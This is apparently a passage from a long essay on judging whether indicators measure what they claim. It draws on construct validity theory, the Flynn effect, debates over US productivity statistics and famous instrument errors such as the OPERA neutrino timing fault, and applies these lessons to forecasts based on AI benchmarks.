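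Kane's method is to write out every step in the argument from a performance to a decision and then look for the weakest one. Suppose an AI system solves 80% of the 500 programming problems in a benchmark. A forecaster who concludes that software will soon cost much less to produce has assumed that the answers were marked correctly, that the system would do as well on other problems of the same type, that these problems resemble the work of professional programmers, and that firms would use the system if it could do that work. Evidence for the early steps does not support the later ones, so even a test with a million problems would not show what firms will do.

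*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies this approach to AI. In one of its examples, a system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. This is decent evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The wider the gap between what researchers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. A benchmark that fails to support a grand claim may still be useful, because it may support a more modest one.

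How a score is used also matters for policy. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the systemic-risk class have more obligations. A benchmark that ranks models well for a customer choosing between them might still be a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

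### Whether the attribute causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that psychologists had made validity too complicated. By their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, so a test can be valid before anyone has evidence that it is. They argued that researchers looking for that evidence should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

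An indicator can correlate with a quantity without measuring it. Thunder is louder and lightning brighter when a storm is close, so a microphone's readings could track the brightness of the lightning almost perfectly. The readings would be a useful guide to brightness, but the microphone measures sound, and shining a bright light at it would not change them. A definition of validity based on correlation would count the microphone as a nearly perfect light meter, while the causal definition correctly rules it out.

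A correlation between benchmark scores and useful ability may hold for years while developers train general systems, then weaken once they start training systems on problems much like those in the benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl repeat an old distinction that applies here. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test is a valid measure of intellectual ability, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor one.

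The causal account also distinguishes measurement from indexing. A researcher who averages income, education and neighbourhood quality to get "socioeconomic status" has built a summary of the three, not detected something that caused them. The choice of components depends on what the summary is for. An index that averages a model's scores on ten AI benchmarks is probably also a summary of this kind. We can ask whether each benchmark is valid, but changing the set of benchmarks changes what the index is about.

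### Which account suits language models?

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account fits large language models best. He objects that the causal account requires reasoning to exist inside a model as a real attribute, and nobody is sure what that would mean. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, but have not convincingly found one for anything as broad as reasoning. He also objects that Messick and Kane give little help in deciding what "reasoning" is. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

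Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw up the network before they write the benchmark. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, in which reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a logical puzzle. Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and test whether that score relates to others as the theory predicts. For example, it should rise with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. If the predictions fail, either the benchmarks or the network needs revision. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first, because benchmark builders have only recently begun to validate them carefully. This doubt should apply to high scores as well as low ones.

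Borsboom and colleagues raise the strong objection that networks in psychology are too vague to pick out one construct. For example, many things besides intelligence correlate with general knowledge and with staying out of prison. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to build detailed networks because they cannot give the same people hundreds of tests, but anyone can do this with a language model.

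That is an advantage, but it may not be enough. Newer models tend to be larger and better trained, and to improve on almost everything at once. Their scores on "reasoning" and "working memory" could therefore correlate strongly even if neither benchmark measured what it was named for. Reasoning scores might well correlate with emotional intelligence scores too, contrary to the human theory, and researchers would have to decide whether the benchmarks were bad or language models differ from people. Freiesleben accepts that the human theory may need changing.

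The causal account is useful even to a forecaster who doubts that "reasoning" names a real thing inside a model. That forecaster can still ask whether the model scored well because its training data contained the answers, and can test this by rewriting the questions. Kane's approach is the most useful for deciding what to do about a score. Some theorists regard the accounts as complementary, and for forecasting that seems right. The network supplies predictions to check, the causal account exposes rival explanations, and Kane's written-out argument shows how far a conclusion goes beyond the data.

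### Rising IQ scores

The best-known dispute about whether an indicator still measured its construct concerns intelligence tests. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, James Flynn recalls receiving data in November 1984 that showed enormous gains among Dutch men in a single generation. Similar gains were later found in all of the almost thirty countries with data. *Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests* (Neisser, 1997) reports that scores rose by about three points a decade on standard broad tests, and by more on some specialised ones.

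Flynn's 1987 paper *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* reported gains of between 5 and 25 points in one generation. Some of the largest were on tests of abstract reasoning designed to be independent of schooling and culture. The Dutch gain was about 20 points. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so moving the whole distribution up by 20 points would raise the share of people above the old mark of 130 from about 2% to about 25%. People above 150 would become roughly fifty times as common.

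Flynn thought that a real rise in intelligence on this scale would be obvious. Teachers would be astonished by their pupils, and the Netherlands would be enjoying a cultural renaissance, but he found no sign of either. According to EBSCO's *Flynn effect*, adults would probably also have noticed that their parents were much less intelligent than they were. He concluded that the tests measured only a correlate of intelligence, with a weak causal link to it.

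Flynn's argument is the same kind that a sceptic makes when AI systems' scores soar and economic growth stays ordinary. It is a good argument, but it also relies on a linking assumption, that a more intelligent generation would visibly achieve more within a few decades. Perhaps it would do so only if schools, employers and laboratories changed as well. Flynn's evidence made a 20-point rise in intelligence hard to believe, but it could not show whether intelligence rose at all or, if it did, by how much.

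The gains did not make the tests useless, either. Graham (2001) cautions that they are weak evidence about a test's validity within one period. A test can rank today's eighteen-year-olds sensibly and still mismeasure the gap between them and their grandfathers. Similarly, a thermometer whose zero point drifts over the years can still show which of two patients has the higher fever today.

### Measurement invariance

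Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it if the same score means the same level of the construct across the groups, times or versions being compared. More exactly, two people with the same ability should have the same chance of each possible score, whichever generation they belong to.

Researchers can't observe ability directly, but they can check for invariance using a test with several parts. In a simple model, a group's average score on each part equals a fixed starting value plus the group's average ability multiplied by a weight, which reflects how strongly that part depends on ability. Invariance requires the starting values and the weights to be the same for both generations.

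Suppose that one extra point of ability adds 0.8 points to a section on finding similarities and 0.7 points to an arithmetic section. If average ability rises by 10 points, the average scores should rise by 8 and 7. If they instead rise by 16 and 2, the first gain implies that ability rose by 20 points and the second implies about 3, so something other than the shared ability must have changed. This kind of pattern appeared on Wechsler's test for children, where EBSCO reports that similarities scores rose hugely over the decades while arithmetic scores rose much less.

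In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues ran the full statistical version of this check on five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, each comparing two generations or age groups tested years apart. In all five, the model with the same starting values and weights for both groups fitted badly. They concluded that the gains were not simply increases in the abilities the tests were designed to measure. Some parts of the tests had become easier for people of the same underlying ability.

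Their result is stronger than Flynn's in one important way, because it depends on the pattern of scores within the tests and not on expectations of a renaissance. But it does not show that intelligence stayed the same, since there may be a real gain beneath the changes in particular sections. It also does not identify why some parts became easier. People may have become more used to tests, for instance, or more willing to guess.

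Flynn came to emphasise changes in how people think. Someone in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have answered that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives more credit for answering that both are mammals, which comes more easily to people who have spent years at school sorting things into abstract categories. This change in thinking may matter a great deal, but it is narrower than a general rise in intelligence. Researchers made progress by splitting the construct, as Cronbach and Meehl had allowed, and looking for gains in each part.

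The same check applies whenever someone uses a fixed test to compare AI models released years apart, or to compare a model with people. A model trained on the test questions and one that wasn't can get the same score for different reasons. Freiesleben observes that a test's validity depends partly on who is taking it, so a test that psychologists have thoroughly validated on people still needs to be validated for machines.

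### Questions for any indicator

A forecaster can turn these accounts into questions and answer them before the next reading comes out, when the answers are less likely to depend on whether the forecaster likes the result.

- What is the indicator a measure of, and do the people arguing about it mean the same thing? A survey of "AI adoption" could count firms that have bought a subscription or firms that have reorganised their work around AI.
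- If the reading does reflect that construct, what else should be true? Someone who believes that AI has doubled programmers' output should expect more finished software, and should be able to say roughly when.
- Does a measure with different weaknesses agree? Two surveys of the same managers share most of their errors, whereas a survey and a set of payroll records share few.
- What else could have moved the number? For a test score this might be leaked answers, extra attempts or a more generous marking scheme.
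- Does the same value mean the same thing at both ends of the comparison? If the test, the people taking it or the way statisticians compile the figure has changed, the forecaster needs evidence that the readings are still comparable, such as an old version run again alongside the new one.
- Which conclusion does the reading have to support? A benchmark may be good enough to show that this year's model beats last year's, and still tell a forecaster very little about when the economy will feel the difference.

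## When were economic statistics wrong, and when were the doubts about them wrong?

American economists have twice argued, in much the same way, that the productivity statistics were missing the effects of new technology. The argument was largely right in the mid-1990s and largely wrong after 2004.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Statisticians take the money value of what businesses produce, remove the effect of rising prices, and divide by hours worked. If they overstate inflation by one percentage point, they understate the growth of output and productivity by the same amount. Most disputes about whether gains from technology are missing from the statistics are therefore about how to measure prices.

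### Solow's puzzle

Robert Solow made his remark about the computer age in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987, according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*. In the sentence before it, quoted by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, he wrote that everyone felt they were living through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. In the official data used in Syverson's (2016) *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, output per hour in American business grew 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973 and only about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994.

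The first explanation on the list that Triplett (1998) reviewed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* was that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. A type of capital adds to growth roughly its share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of its stock. If computers earned 1% of income and their stock grew 20% a year, they would add only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Oliner and Sichel (1994) concluded that even rapid growth in purchases of hardware and software would probably not speed up economic growth much.

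Another explanation was that new technology can take a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors took a generation to do so in manufacturing. Factories built for steam engines were tall and narrow, and firms got the full benefit of the motors only when they built new plants on one level.

The third was mismeasurement. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), asked in a speech what a unit of software is, and how to compare the price of a cataract operation with its price forty years earlier, when the procedure was quite different. Greenspan (1996) thought bad data and delay both contributed.

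These explanations lead to different expectations. If firms had too few computers, productivity growth would rise only when they owned many more. If the gains were delayed, it would rise later, mainly in the industries that had invested most. If the statistics were wrong, productivity might already be growing well, and better statistics would show it.

### Greenspan's doubts

Greenspan had been suspicious for years by then. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces his views through the transcripts of the committee that sets American interest rates. In December 1992, partly because of a breakfast with manufacturers, he suggested that long-run productivity growth might have risen. He admitted that the improvement might also be a temporary effect of firms using their workers more fully after a recession. A few months earlier the staff economist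 David Stockton had told him that he wouldn't bet on a new trend, because many people had made that mistake in the early 1980s.

At the end of 1995 Greenspan told the committee that "the data are lousy". His better evidence came from profits. Suppose wages rise 4% a year and productivity rises 1%, so that the labour in each unit of output costs about 3% more. If prices rise only 2%, profit margins should shrink. But in the mid-1990s profits were rising strongly while inflation stayed low, which made sense only if productivity was growing faster than the published figures showed.

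In 1996 he asked two staff economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the figures sector by sector. Output per hour had risen about 1.75% a year since 1973 in companies outside finance, and about 1.25% in private business as a whole. Those companies made up about two-thirds of the total, so productivity everywhere else must have stood still for more than two decades. In some service industries it had apparently fallen from 1977 to 1994, by an average of 2.8% a year in legal services, 1.8% in health care and 1.3% in car repair.

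Corrado and Slifman thought this implausible. In unincorporated businesses, mostly partnerships and sole traders, measured productivity had fallen about 0.5% a year since 1980, yet the owners' share of income had held up. In the accounts, both could be true because these businesses' prices had supposedly risen 6.7% a year since 1976, compared with 4% at corporations. Customers would have had to keep paying higher prices to increasingly inefficient businesses for twenty years. Statisticians had more likely overstated the rise in service prices.

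To gauge the size of the error, they assumed that productivity had been flat in the service industries where measured productivity had fallen. This raised total productivity growth by nearly half a percentage point a year. They also compared two ways of adding up the economy, which should agree but use different records. Productivity had grown 0.9% a year since 1990 when measured by spending and 1.2% when measured by incomes.

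Greenspan later said that the study was his main evidence against colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates at once. The American Prospect has objected that this makes no sense as the story is usually told, because statistics that understate productivity growth also understate economic growth. The objection is right if the error is steady. If the economy and its capacity are both growing half a point faster than anyone thought, the gap between them is unchanged, and so is the danger of inflation. The two-decade error in services showed that the data were poor but gave no reason to keep interest rates low. The case for low rates depended on a recent acceleration in productivity growth, and the evidence for that was the profits, the stable prices and the faster growth on the income side.

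### What the revisions and the revival showed

Productivity growth did speed up in the late 1990s. Plosser (1999), using data available that September, put it at 1.1% a year for 1974 to 1995 and 2.05% for 1996 to mid-1999. In the later data that Syverson used, growth averaged 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Anderson and Kliesen conclude that revisions brought the published figures into line with the faster growth that Greenspan's business contacts had suggested. Most forecasters took longer to notice. In a regular survey of private forecasters, the estimate of long-run productivity growth stayed around 1.5% until 2000.

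Not every revision supported Greenspan's view. In 2001 statisticians cut their estimate of growth over three recent years from 2.94% to 2.48% a year. The cut eliminated the acceleration they had previously reported for 1999 (St. Louis Fed, 2001), but the revised rate was still well above the old trend.

The pattern of the revival favours the explanation that the gains from information technology (IT) were delayed. Productivity growth sped up by about one percentage point more in industries that used IT intensively than in other industries, according to *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a New York Fed paper. *The 1990s acceleration in labor productivity* reports that services, which used IT heavily, led the acceleration. The explanation that IT had only a small effect was probably correct for its time, but it was a poor basis for a forecast because IT prices began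 to fall faster. Official prices for IT equipment and software had been falling about 2% a year, and after 1995 they fell about 6% a year, so firms bought far more.

Mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slow productivity growth that had puzzled Solow. Later data put productivity growth in 1974–94 at about 1.5%, about 0.4 points above Plosser's figure for nearly the same years, partly because statisticians began counting software as investment in 1999. But 1.5% is still far below the 2.7% of the preceding decades.

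Greenspan first suspected a new productivity trend in 1992, but economists now date the acceleration to about 1995, so there was probably no new trend for the statistics to miss when he began to doubt them. His doubts became well founded later, when profits, prices and incomes all conflicted with the productivity figures.

### The Boskin Commission

The Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford, to study the consumer price index, the main measure of American inflation. The Boston Globe gave an early estimate that the index overstated inflation by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The final report, in December 1996, put the overstatement at 1.1 points, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

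About 0.4 points arose because the index did not fully allow for shoppers switching to whatever had become relatively cheaper, such as from beef to chicken. Another 0.1 came from the spread of discount stores, and the remaining 0.6 came from new products and better quality. Mobile phones, for example, entered the index a decade or so after they went on sale, by which time their price had already fallen about 80%.

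Critics focused on the 0.6 points, which depended heavily on the commissioners' judgement of how much each kind of product had improved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics replied that it already removed a good deal of quality improvement from its prices. The economist Dean Baker argued that if the error had been 1.1 points a year from 1960 to 1996, American incomes in 1960 would have bought about a third less than the official figures imply, making a typical family of the period implausibly poor. A later expert panel led by Charles Schultze favoured an estimate smaller than 1.1 points, while other academic work found a larger one.

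The government also stood to gain financially, because pensions and tax thresholds rise with the index. The commission estimated that correcting the error would reduce the national debt by almost $700 billion within a decade. Critics pointed out that the commissioners had all already thought the index was too high. Like Eddington's enthusiasm for Einstein, their prior view was a reason for suspicion but not evidence of a mistake.

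The direction of the error was never really in dispute, and the Bureau adopted many of the proposed changes. Baker's question also matters for productivity. A constant error would have lowered measured productivity growth by the same amount in every decade, so it would explain none of the slowdown after 1973. To attribute the slowdown to the error, someone has to show when and why the error grew.

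### The missing $2.7 trillion

American productivity growth slowed again after 2004, while smartphones, social networks and online video were spreading. Many of these products are free, and several economists and investment banks suggested that the statistics did not count them. Syverson asked how much output would have to be missing to explain the slowdown.

In his calculation, output per hour grew 0.711% a quarter from 1995 to 2004 and 0.330% a quarter from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. The difference of 0.381 percentage points compounds over 43 quarters to 1.00381⁴³ = 1.178, so output would have been 17.8% higher without the slowdown. With annual GDP at $18.06 trillion, that is an extra $3.2 trillion.

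But the business figures cover only about three-quarters of GDP. Using a measure for the whole economy, Syverson found a slowdown of 0.324 points a quarter, which gives 15%, or $2.7 trillion a year ($8,400 per American). He chose this lower figure because it made the mismeasurement explanation easier to defend.

Free services may well be worth a great deal, but GDP has never counted consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Consumer surplus was also large in 2004, so to explain the slowdown, new technology would have had to create an additional $8,400 a person of uncounted value since then.

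### Whether the error grew

The same point applies to any kind of error. True growth equals measured growth plus whatever the statistics miss, so a steady error cancels out when economists compare two periods. Comparing decades therefore requires measurement invariance, just as comparing generations of test-takers does. To explain a slowdown of 1.8 points, the statistics must have understated annual growth by 1.8 points more after 2004 than before.

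Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, estimated the error in both periods. They replaced official prices for computers, communications equipment, other electronics and software with ones that account more fully for improvements in quality. They also counted spending on intangibles such as training, branding and reorganisation, and made rough corrections for faster internet connections, online shopping, fracking and global trade. Their results for output per hour in American business, in percentage points a year, are as follows.

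| | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published growth | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Equipment, software and intangibles | +0.49 | +0.18 | +0.31 |
| Internet, online shopping, fracking and trade | about −0.10 | about +0.10 | about −0.20 |
| Corrected growth | about 3.65 | about 1.72 | about 1.93 |

Their corrections raise growth in both periods, but they raise it more in the earlier one, so the slowdown gets slightly worse.

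Official computer prices became less accurate after 2004, but the errors had less effect on measured growth because America had largely stopped making the machines. The official figures understated the yearly fall in prices by about 8 percentage points in 1995–2004 and by about 12 points afterwards. Meanwhile, computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. As a rough illustration, an error of 8 points on 2.9% of output lowers measured growth by 0.23 points, while an error of 12 points on 0.5% lowers it by only 0.06.

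Byrne and colleagues also found that productivity slowed in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, including manufacturing, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade. Free digital services can't explain that slowdown. In their view, most of the benefit of these services lies outside the market economy, because watching videos online takes a household's own time, much like playing football with the children. Even if GDP included the gain, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, compared with a slowdown of about 1.75 points.

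They acknowledged that their confidence in the price data had fallen. By 2014 about 68% of IT investment was in software and specialised equipment, whose prices are especially hard to track. So they tried assuming that software prices had fallen 5% a year faster than reported, but only after 2004. This added about 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth.

### Syverson's four checks

Without correcting any prices, Syverson worked out what else should be true if uncounted digital products had caused the slowdown.

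If the productivity slowdown were mainly a failure to measure digital output, countries that use or produce more digital technology should have slowed more. Productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 countries examined, from an average of 2.6% a year to 1.4%. The size of the fall was not clearly related to the share of homes with broadband or to digital industries' share of the economy. The broadband comparison covers only 25 countries, so it can't exclude a modest link, but a dominant one should have been visible.

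If uncounted benefits of the internet explained the $2.7 trillion of missing output, estimates of the internet's value should be near that figure. Most that Syverson found were below $150 billion. The largest counts people's time as part of what they spend. He valued 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, or about $86,300 a year, and added $42,100 of income. One study had put the benefit of the internet at up to 3% of such a total, or about $3,850 a person. Counting only the 80% of people with broadband and subtracting the benefit that already existed in 2004 leaves $842 billion. This is less than a third of the missing output, even though he valued every leisure hour of every person, employed or not, at the average wage.

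If the missing output came from the digital industries, they should have been able to produce it. In 2004 they made up 7.7% of GDP, even with film studios and broadcasters included. If they had produced all of the missing output, their output per worker would have risen 363% in eleven years. Output per worker among makers of durable goods, who led the earlier boom, rose 83% from 1995 to 2004.

Finally, if firms were paying workers to make products and then giving them away, national income should exceed national spending, because the wages would count as income but the free products would not count as spending. Income did exceed spending after 2004, by about 0.4% of GDP a year. But the gap had opened in 1998, during the boom, and the extra income went to profits while labour's share fell.

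Syverson considered none of these checks decisive alone, but together they led him to conclude that much, and probably most, of the slowdown was real. Because the checks have such different weaknesses, it would take several unrelated mistakes to overturn that conclusion. Syverson (2017) published the same four checks in a journal.

### The productivity J-curve

Syverson rejected mismeasurement as the explanation for slow productivity growth, but he was not a pessimist about technology. *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) lists mismeasurement as one possible explanation, along with false hopes, gains that a few firms capture or waste effort fighting over, and delays while businesses reorganise. With Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he worked out how such delays could themselves distort the statistics. They called this effect the productivity J-curve and had AI in mind as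 well as computers.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make goods worth 100. The firm buys a new technology and assigns 10 of the workers to redesign how everyone works, so it sells goods worth only 90. The statistics show a 10% fall in productivity because they count those ten workers' hours but not the redesign, which is a valuable asset. A few years later, all 100 workers are making goods again, and the redesign has raised their output to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120, but the true rise is a fifth, from 100 to 120. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J.

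The effect is easiest to state for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, and Byrne and colleagues give the formula. If investment is a share *s* of output, capital earns a share *k* of income, and true investment grows *q* points a year faster than the statistics record, the statistics at first understate productivity growth by about *s* × *q*. Once the unrecorded capital has built up, it is also an unrecorded input, and the understatement becomes (*s* − *k*) × *q*. Since *k* is normally larger than *s*, this is negative, which means the statistics overstate productivity growth. With *s* at 0.2, *k* at 0.35 and *q* at 2, they understate it by 0.4 points at first and later overstate it by 0.3.

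Greenspan had noticed the first half of this in 1995, when he told his committee that in-house training created value that was reflected in stock prices but not in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson similarly used stock-market values to infer how much unrecorded investment accompanies each dollar of recorded investment. They estimated that the true level of total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

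Those figures make the J-curve important, but it is too small to explain most of the productivity slowdown. From 2004 to 2017 the gap widened by about 4%, or 0.3% a year, while total factor productivity growth had slowed by about 1.25 percentage points. The J-curve would therefore explain only a quarter of the slowdown even if it had caused no error before 2004. The gap had already reached 11.3% by then, so the J-curve's share is smaller still.

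The J-curve has definite implications, unlike an open-ended claim that the gains will come later. Firms should be visibly spending on training and reorganisation, investors should value them above their recorded assets, and measured growth should eventually exceed true growth.

### What separated the good doubt from the bad one

Both doubts had nearly the same believable mechanism, which is that statisticians struggle to put a price on new and better products. So a believable mechanism is necessary, but it is weak evidence that a doubt is right, because clever people can usually come up with one.

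Independent data helped show whether the statistics or the doubts about them were wrong. In 1996, profits, inflation and the income side of the national accounts all suggested that the productivity figures were too low. After 2004, the evidence mostly supported the statistics, since productivity had also slowed abroad and in industries that are easy to measure.

The errors also differed in size relative to what they had to explain. Corrado and Slifman's estimated error of half a percentage point was large compared with a published growth rate of about 1%. The most generous estimate of uncounted internet benefits was less than a third of what the later doubters needed for their argument to hold.

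Timing is the easiest condition to forget, and Greenspan did not always meet it. The error in service prices was old, so it was not evidence that anything had changed in the 1990s, and he first suspected a new trend about three years too early. For those who doubted the slowdown after 2004 to be right, the error had to have grown sharply as the slowdown began, but Byrne and colleagues found that it had shrunk slightly. A forecaster who says that free chatbots hide AI's contribution to GDP likewise has to show that the statistics miss more now than they did when search engines and social networks were new.

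## When was the scientific instrument at fault, and when was the theory?

Scientists can often build a second instrument to check a reading, whereas economists cannot build a second economy to check their statistics. Even so, scientists have taken anywhere from a few months to several decades to settle a conflict between a reading and a theory. The surprising reading was wrong in the disputes over satellite temperature records and neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but right in those over Antarctic ozone and neutrinos from the sun.

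### Satellite temperature records

In 1990 Roy Spencer of NASA and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) published a temperature record for the lower atmosphere, calculated from satellite measurements of microwaves emitted by the air since the late 1970s. From 1979 to 1995 the record showed a cooling of 0.05 °C a decade at a height of about 3.5 km, while thermometers at the surface showed a warming of 0.13 °C a decade.

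People who doubted global warming had a decent argument for trusting the satellites, because weather balloons showed much the same cooling. Some climate scientists suspected an error in the satellite record, perhaps from combining the readings of successive satellites. The satellite and surface records could also both have been right, since the stratosphere was cooling and surface warming might fade with height.

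In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel found an error. The satellites do not measure the air at 3.5 km directly. The instrument scans from side to side, and Spencer and Christy combined its views nearly straight down (N) with its slanting views (L), which reflect slightly higher air:

temperature of the lower air = 4N − 3L.

Friction with the thin upper air had lowered the satellites by about 20 km in 17 years, which changed the angle of every view. This added a false warming of 0.008 °C a decade to N and 0.052 °C a decade to L. In the formula, these errors combined to give 4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052, a false cooling of 0.12 °C a decade. The timing also fitted this explanation, because the lower air had seemed to cool relative to the air above it mainly in 1979–83 and 1989–92, when an active sun expanded the upper atmosphere and the satellites sank fastest.

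According to Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate*, Christy agreed that the effect was real but said he had found three other errors that offset it. The National Center for Public Policy Research, an advocacy group, objected in *Study Challenging Validity of Satellite Global Temperature Data Flawed* (1998) that Wentz and Schabel had corrected a false cooling but ignored causes of false warming. The objection was fair in principle, because correcting only the errors that run one way biases the result. The group also cited balloon readings, but this evidence was weaker than it looked, because researchers later found biases in those readings too.

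The satellites also pass overhead at different times of day as the years go by. If one passes at 2 p.m. at first and at 4 p.m. some years later, ordinary afternoon cooling can look like a long-term trend. Spencer and Christy had corrected for this, but in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that the correction had the wrong sign. *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, a summary from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), gives the trends after UAH fixed the error.

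| Record | Trend (°C a decade) |
|---|---|
| Surface thermometers, 1979–95 | +0.13 |
| Satellites, 1979–95, as first published | −0.05 |
| Satellites, 1979–95, corrected for falling orbits | +0.07 |
| Satellites, with Christy's offsetting corrections as well | −0.01 |
| UAH, after the 2005 correction | +0.12 |
| Mears and Wentz, 2005 | +0.19 |
| Two other analyses of the satellite data | +0.20 and +0.24 |

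The last three rows include warm years after 1995, so the corrections account for only part of the rise.

It took fifteen years for every satellite record to show warming, and even then the groups' estimates of how much differed by a factor of two. Climate models predict that the lower atmosphere warms faster than the surface. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, two groups find that it does and UAH finds that it doesn't. Those two groups correct for the time of day with a climate model's simulation of the daily cycle, whereas UAH compares satellites that were in orbit together. A doubter can fairly ask whether a record corrected with a climate model can test climate models, although the daily cycle is separate from the long-term trend.

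### Neutrinos faster than light

Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass easily through rock. The OPERA experiment timed them over the 730 km from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In September 2011 the team reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The original version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) put the uncertainty at 6.9 nanoseconds from chance and 7.4 from the equipment, so the anomaly was about six times the combined uncertainty.

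The team had looked for a fault for months without finding one and asked other physicists to look too. Theorists explored the possibility that the measurement was right, and *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) describes "a blossom of novel theories" to explain faster-than-light neutrinos.

There were already good reasons to blame the measurement. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 170,000 light years away. If its neutrinos had beaten light by the same proportion as OPERA's (about 25 parts per million), they would have arrived about four years before the light (170,000 × 0.000025). They arrived within hours of it. But those neutrinos had over a thousand times less energy than OPERA's, so both results could be right if a neutrino's speed depended on its energy. Within days of OPERA's announcement, Cohen and Glashow (2011) made that explanation harder to defend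 in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*. They calculated that neutrinos moving as fast as OPERA reported would lose energy by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons, so the beam would have reached Italy with few high-energy neutrinos left.

The first recheck supported the anomaly. CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long so that the team could match each neutrino to its pulse, and 20 neutrinos again arrived early. This ruled out an error from the long pulses in the original experiment, but not an error in the clock, because the team used the same clock.

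That winter the team re-measured its timing system and found that a badly connected optical cable was delaying the signal from the GPS receiver to the detector's main clock by 73 nanoseconds compared with 2006 and 2007. The delay set the clock back, which made the neutrinos look early. The clock also ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. This error grew to as much as 74 nanoseconds between resets, which happened every 0.6 seconds, and it made the neutrinos look late, partly cancelling the first error. After correcting both, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, which is within the measurement's uncertainty of zero.

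Physicists could also date the cable fault, because some cosmic-ray particles cross OPERA and then a neighbouring detector called LVD, about 160 m away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. The fault therefore covered the whole period of the neutrino measurements, and the two detectors' records already contained evidence of it.

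Another neighbour, ICARUS, had its own timing system and found that seven neutrinos from the same beam had travelled at the speed of light. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), a press release with later updates, records that four experiments agreed on that speed by 8 June 2012, less than nine months after OPERA's announcement. OPERA's final figure, in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), was a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from light's travel time.

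### The Antarctic ozone hole

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. In the early 1980s scientists expected industrial chemicals called CFCs to reduce this ozone by only about 1% a decade. But in May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been falling steeply each October. In 1983 it had dropped below 200 Dobson units, the usual unit for the amount of ozone overhead.

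NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, so people asked why NASA hadn't noticed the hole. In the popular version of the story, which appears in the Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA had told its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and its scientists found the hole only when they went back to the data after Farman's paper.

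NASA's software kept the low ozone readings over Antarctica. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim repeatedly heard from colleagues that it had deleted them, but they could not give a source, so he wrote to NASA. He published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the data, explained that the software marked readings below 180 units as suspect but did not remove them. He traced the myth to a colleague who had not worked on the data and gave a wrong answer on a television programme.

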